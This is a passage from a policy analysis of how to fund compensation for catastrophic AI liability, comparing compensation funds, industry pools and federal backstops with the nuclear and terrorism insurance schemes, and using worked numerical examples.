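A compensation fund pays victims without relying on an insurance policy. It can help when the responsible firm is unknown, uninsured or bankrupt, and can then try to recover the money from the firm. The state funds for leaking fuel tanks served part of this purpose.

A fund that only covers gaps in insurance costs little while most firms are insured. Suppose 1,000 robot operators each have a 1% chance a year of causing a €3 million loss, and 50 of them are uninsured and unable to pay anything. The fund's expected cost is €1.5 million a year, or €1,500 for each of the 1,000 operators. If insurers leave and all 1,000 depend on the fund, the cost rises to €30 million, or €30,000 each. A legislature should therefore decide in advance whether the fund may raise its levy, borrow, or pay victims less.

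Agreeing on contributions to a shared fund can take years. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which came into force in 2015, set up an international fund that could add about $57 million after a nuclear accident in the United States. US nuclear suppliers are supposed to pay the country's contributions, but in February 2025 the Energy Department was still working out how to divide them among the suppliers.

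An assigned-risk pool distributes customers whom insurers have refused. Each insurer in the market must take some of them, or a share of their losses, usually in proportion to its sales. This works best in a market like car insurance, where many companies want to keep selling to other customers. A pool could help a delivery company that every insurer had turned down, but it would do little if insurers had left AI altogether, because none would remain to take the company. The law would then have to make insurers in other lines take part. Faure's objection to making insurers accept every applicant also applies to these pools.

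### A $3 billion loss, layer by layer

Suppose one developer causes a $3 billion loss. Its private insurance pays the first $300 million, a catastrophe bond pays the next $500 million, and eight developers, including the one at fault, split the rest equally.

| What is still in place | Insurance pays | Bond pays | Each developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $300 million | $500 million | $275 million |
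| No private insurance | – | $500 million | $312.5 million |
| No insurance and no bond | – | – | $375 million |

If both lower layers disappear, each developer's bill rises by $100 million and victims still receive $3 billion, provided the law lets the bill rise. If it capped each payment at $275 million, the amount that was enough when the law was drafted, victims would be $300 million short without the insurance and $800 million short without the bond as well. To guarantee $3 billion whatever insurers and investors do, the cap must be at least $375 million.

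Equal shares would be hard on small developers. A payment of $275 million would be 2.75% of yearly revenue for the developer with $10 billion in the earlier example, and 92% for the one with $300 million. The nuclear scheme charges by reactor, so a company with ten reactors pays ten times as much as a company with one. An AI law could base payments on computing power or revenue instead.

The developer at fault is also the one most likely to be insolvent. If the other seven had to cover its share, each would pay about $314 million. Nuclear law does not require this, since the U.S. Code limits each licensee to its own share. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) lets the regulator pay for an owner that defaults and then recover the money. The U.S. Code (2018) allows the regulator to secure that debt with a lien on the plant and its revenues, and to require the owner to consent to automatic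 loss of its licence. According to FindLaw, owners must also prove every year that they can pay, for example with a surety bond or letter of credit.

A lien on a working power station is worth much more than a lien on a model that customers have just stopped using. An AI law should therefore rely mainly on letters of credit or cash that developers provide before any accident.

If the developer at fault is still solvent, it should pay more than the others. Under equal shares, it pays only $275 million of the $2.2 billion left after insurance and the bond, which gives it less reason to be careful. If the law instead required it to pay the first $1 billion from its own assets, the other seven would split the remaining $1.2 billion and pay about $171 million each.

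Pooling fails if the same flaw causes a $3 billion accident at all eight developers. Even if each has a $300 million policy, the policies and the single bond pay only $2.9 billion of the $24 billion in losses, so each developer still owes about $2.64 billion. Each would owe the same without the pool, because what it pays towards the others' accidents equals what they pay towards its own.

The statute also has to define an accident. With a cap of $375 million per developer per accident, the eight developers would owe at most $3 billion if the flaw counted as one accident, and up to $24 billion if it counted as eight. The Congressional Research Service treats reactors separately in its example of an American accident like Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation, and puts the liability limit at $47.8 billion. Media reports it cites put damage to the public from the Fukushima accident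 at more than $90 billion.

A single disaster might also leave all the developers short of money at once, by frightening away the investors and customers they all depend on just as their payments came due. Collecting $275 million over seven years would reduce each annual payment to about $39 million, but victims would wait as long as under the nuclear scheme. The government could instead pay victims at once and collect the instalments itself. Taxpayers would then bear the cost of the delay and any defaults, while the industry would still owe the money.

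### CSIS's staged backstop

In September 2026, CSIS recommended that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI but put it into effect in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and state regulators would identify which losses businesses can't insure. Congress could then set the size of the backstop. Developers and insurers would pay first, the industry would share a second layer of losses, and federal money would cover losses above both layers.

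Parts of the CSIS paper call for a backstop modelled on the terrorism programme, but its recommendation is the nuclear model, because that keeps more private money at risk. The paper attributes to Trout and colleagues an AI scheme with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In their discussion, though, the $500 million is the first layer of the nuclear scheme, and they describe the proportions of their own AI scheme as illustrative, so neither figure should go into a bill as an estimate of how much cover AI needs.

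CSIS wants the statute to define the trigger by specifying the kind of model failure that qualifies, the total loss required, and the official who certifies the event. It cites the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 as a warning. After the attack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, and they settled the dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, in January 2024. A qualifying event is harder to define for AI than for a nuclear reactor, because one model can fail inside thousands of businesses with no shared regulator.

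The backstop has an expected cost even in years when it pays nothing. A 0.5% yearly chance of paying $10 billion, for example, has an expected cost of $50 million a year. CSIS overlooks this when it argues that if AI proves insurable, the backstop will never pay and so will cost nothing. The promise of payment may also change how firms behave before any payment is made.

### China's measures

China's government has taken a more active role in the supply of insurance. CSIS reports that on 2 March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priority sectors. The guidelines call for specialised products and a national system of risk reserves, starting with pilots around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area in the south. PICC, a large state-controlled insurer, already sells cover for generative AI that infringes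 intellectual property, uses someone's likeness or damages a reputation.

This is weak evidence that China has solved catastrophic AI liability. PICC's product does not cover injuries or a failed power grid. Technology insurance premiums reportedly grew about 44% in 2025, but that category includes much more than AI. CSIS doesn't explain who pays into the reserves, when they pay out, or whether victims have any claim on them. A drafter who wants to cite the reserves as a backstop should check those points in the Chinese text of the guidelines.

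### Objections to public cover

Critics of the nuclear scheme call its liability cap an unjustified subsidy, because owners don't pay for the worst accidents they could cause. Supporters reply that the scheme gives victims more certain compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Trout and colleagues add that it has brought the government modest net revenue, and that a government can't credibly promise to refuse help to a vital industry or its victims. On this view, the government should charge for that help in advance rather than provide it free after an accident.

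The government's fee is harder to set. A fee of $50 million would cover the expected loss on the $10 billion promise above. A private insurer that had to hold the full $10 billion would charge about $1.05 billion, at the 10% cost of capital used earlier. The government doesn't have to set that capital aside, but taxpayers still bear the risk, so a $50 million fee includes some subsidy. The legislature should decide openly whether the AI industry deserves that subsidy.

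Public cover can also weaken scrutiny by insurers. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion, with a 1% yearly chance of a full loss. An inspection that halves the chance saves the insurer $5 million a year on average. If the government takes over $700 million of the loss, the saving falls to $1.5 million, and an inspection costing $2 million no longer pays for itself. But if the insurer would never have sold more than $300 million of cover, its saving would have been $1.5 million even without the government. Public cover therefore reduces scrutiny only when it replaces cover that insurers would otherwise have sold.

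Trout and colleagues say the terrorism programme has this weakness. They call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence of moral hazard. The early nuclear fees had a different weakness. According to Trout, the government multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so running the plant more safely did not lower the owner's fee. A backstop for AI could avoid this by varying its fee with test results and refusing cover to developers that ignore safety conditions. But the government would need people who could interpret the tests, and Weil's plan was meant to spare it that work.

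Ending public cover is difficult. Congress created the terrorism programme in 2002 and renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, although it has never paid a claim. Congressman Flood's office called another renewal "must-pass" in *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026). The House approved an extension to 2034 in June 2026 and the Senate approved a different version in September, so the two chambers still had to agree on a text before the programme expires at the end of 2027.

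A brief lapse in December 2014 helps explain why Congress keeps renewing the federal terrorism insurance programme. Insurers had already filed terrorism exclusions that would apply if the programme ended, and these took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The senator was promoting a renewal, so his office had a reason to stress the damage. The same could happen with AI, since insurers have thousands of exclusion filings ready to use.

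The nuclear law ends more gradually, because existing reactors keep their cover for as long as they operate, even after the regulator loses its authority to extend the scheme to new ones. An AI backstop could likewise keep covering policies already in force, and it could raise the private share by a fixed amount each year. Trout also favours an expiry date or a rule that moves more of the risk to private firms over time. Such a schedule makes it easier for the government to withdraw, but a later legislature can repeal it.

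### Parliament's refusal and the case for acting early

For single accidents, the European Parliament's decision in 2020 to reject a publicly funded EU scheme was reasonable. Insurers already sell cover close to the liability ceilings Parliament proposed, and a public fund could remove the pressure on them to offer more cover.

The refusal is much harder to defend when thousands of operators share software with the same fault and a backend operator could owe as much as €20 billion. Parliament's draft would leave each member state to decide after the disaster whether to help, so victims of the same fault could receive different amounts in different countries.

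Trout and colleagues argue for agreeing on a backstop before a crisis. They estimate that the September 2001 attacks cost about $150 billion in direct losses and lost output, including $56 billion for lives and property. Insurers' withdrawal also delayed major building projects. But Trout and colleagues attribute most of the losses to public fear, so a backstop would have prevented only part of the damage. Their forecast that a $100 billion AI disaster could cost the economy several trillion dollars is speculative, and the lead author's employer would benefit from a larger insurance market.

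The better argument for acting early is that a government can ask for more in return for cover before it is desperate. It could require security measures, access for inspectors and regular fees. After a disaster, with hospitals and businesses demanding their tools back, developers would have less reason to accept those terms.

CSIS's concern about setting the amount without data is still valid. A legislature could pass the definitions, fees and safety conditions now, with a small public layer, and require a vote to enlarge that layer once regulators have several years of incident reports. In the EU, this could mean that backend operators pay for a common fund covering failures of shared software, with no public money for ordinary robot accidents.

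### Losses that no fund could cover

Some losses are too large for a government to compensate everyone in full, though it could borrow to pay for part of them, as governments did during the pandemic. The estimated $16 trillion cost of COVID-19 to the United States is about a thousand times the $16.3 billion available after a nuclear accident. Trout points out that governments are themselves judgment-proof against a catastrophe that threatens human survival, since there might be no court to award damages and nobody to receive them.

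Other losses are small enough to pay for but hard to claim. Trout notes that regulation by insurance works poorly for diffuse harms and for harms whose cause nobody can establish. If AI-written falsehoods gradually damaged public trust, for example, no individual could easily prove a loss or identify the developer responsible. A fund can require less proof, but it still needs a way to decide who was harmed and how badly.

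Weil proposes that courts deter the largest catastrophes by awarding extra damages after near misses, so that a developer pays for the disaster it almost caused. Trout replies that courts would struggle to estimate how close a disaster had been, that such awards might violate constitutional limits, and that developers might spend more on lawyers than on safety. Under his own proposal, developers would pay a fee for the danger before training begins, but setting that fee relies on equally uncertain estimates. If a training run could plausibly kill millions of people, neither payment would make it acceptable, and a regulator would need the power to forbid it.
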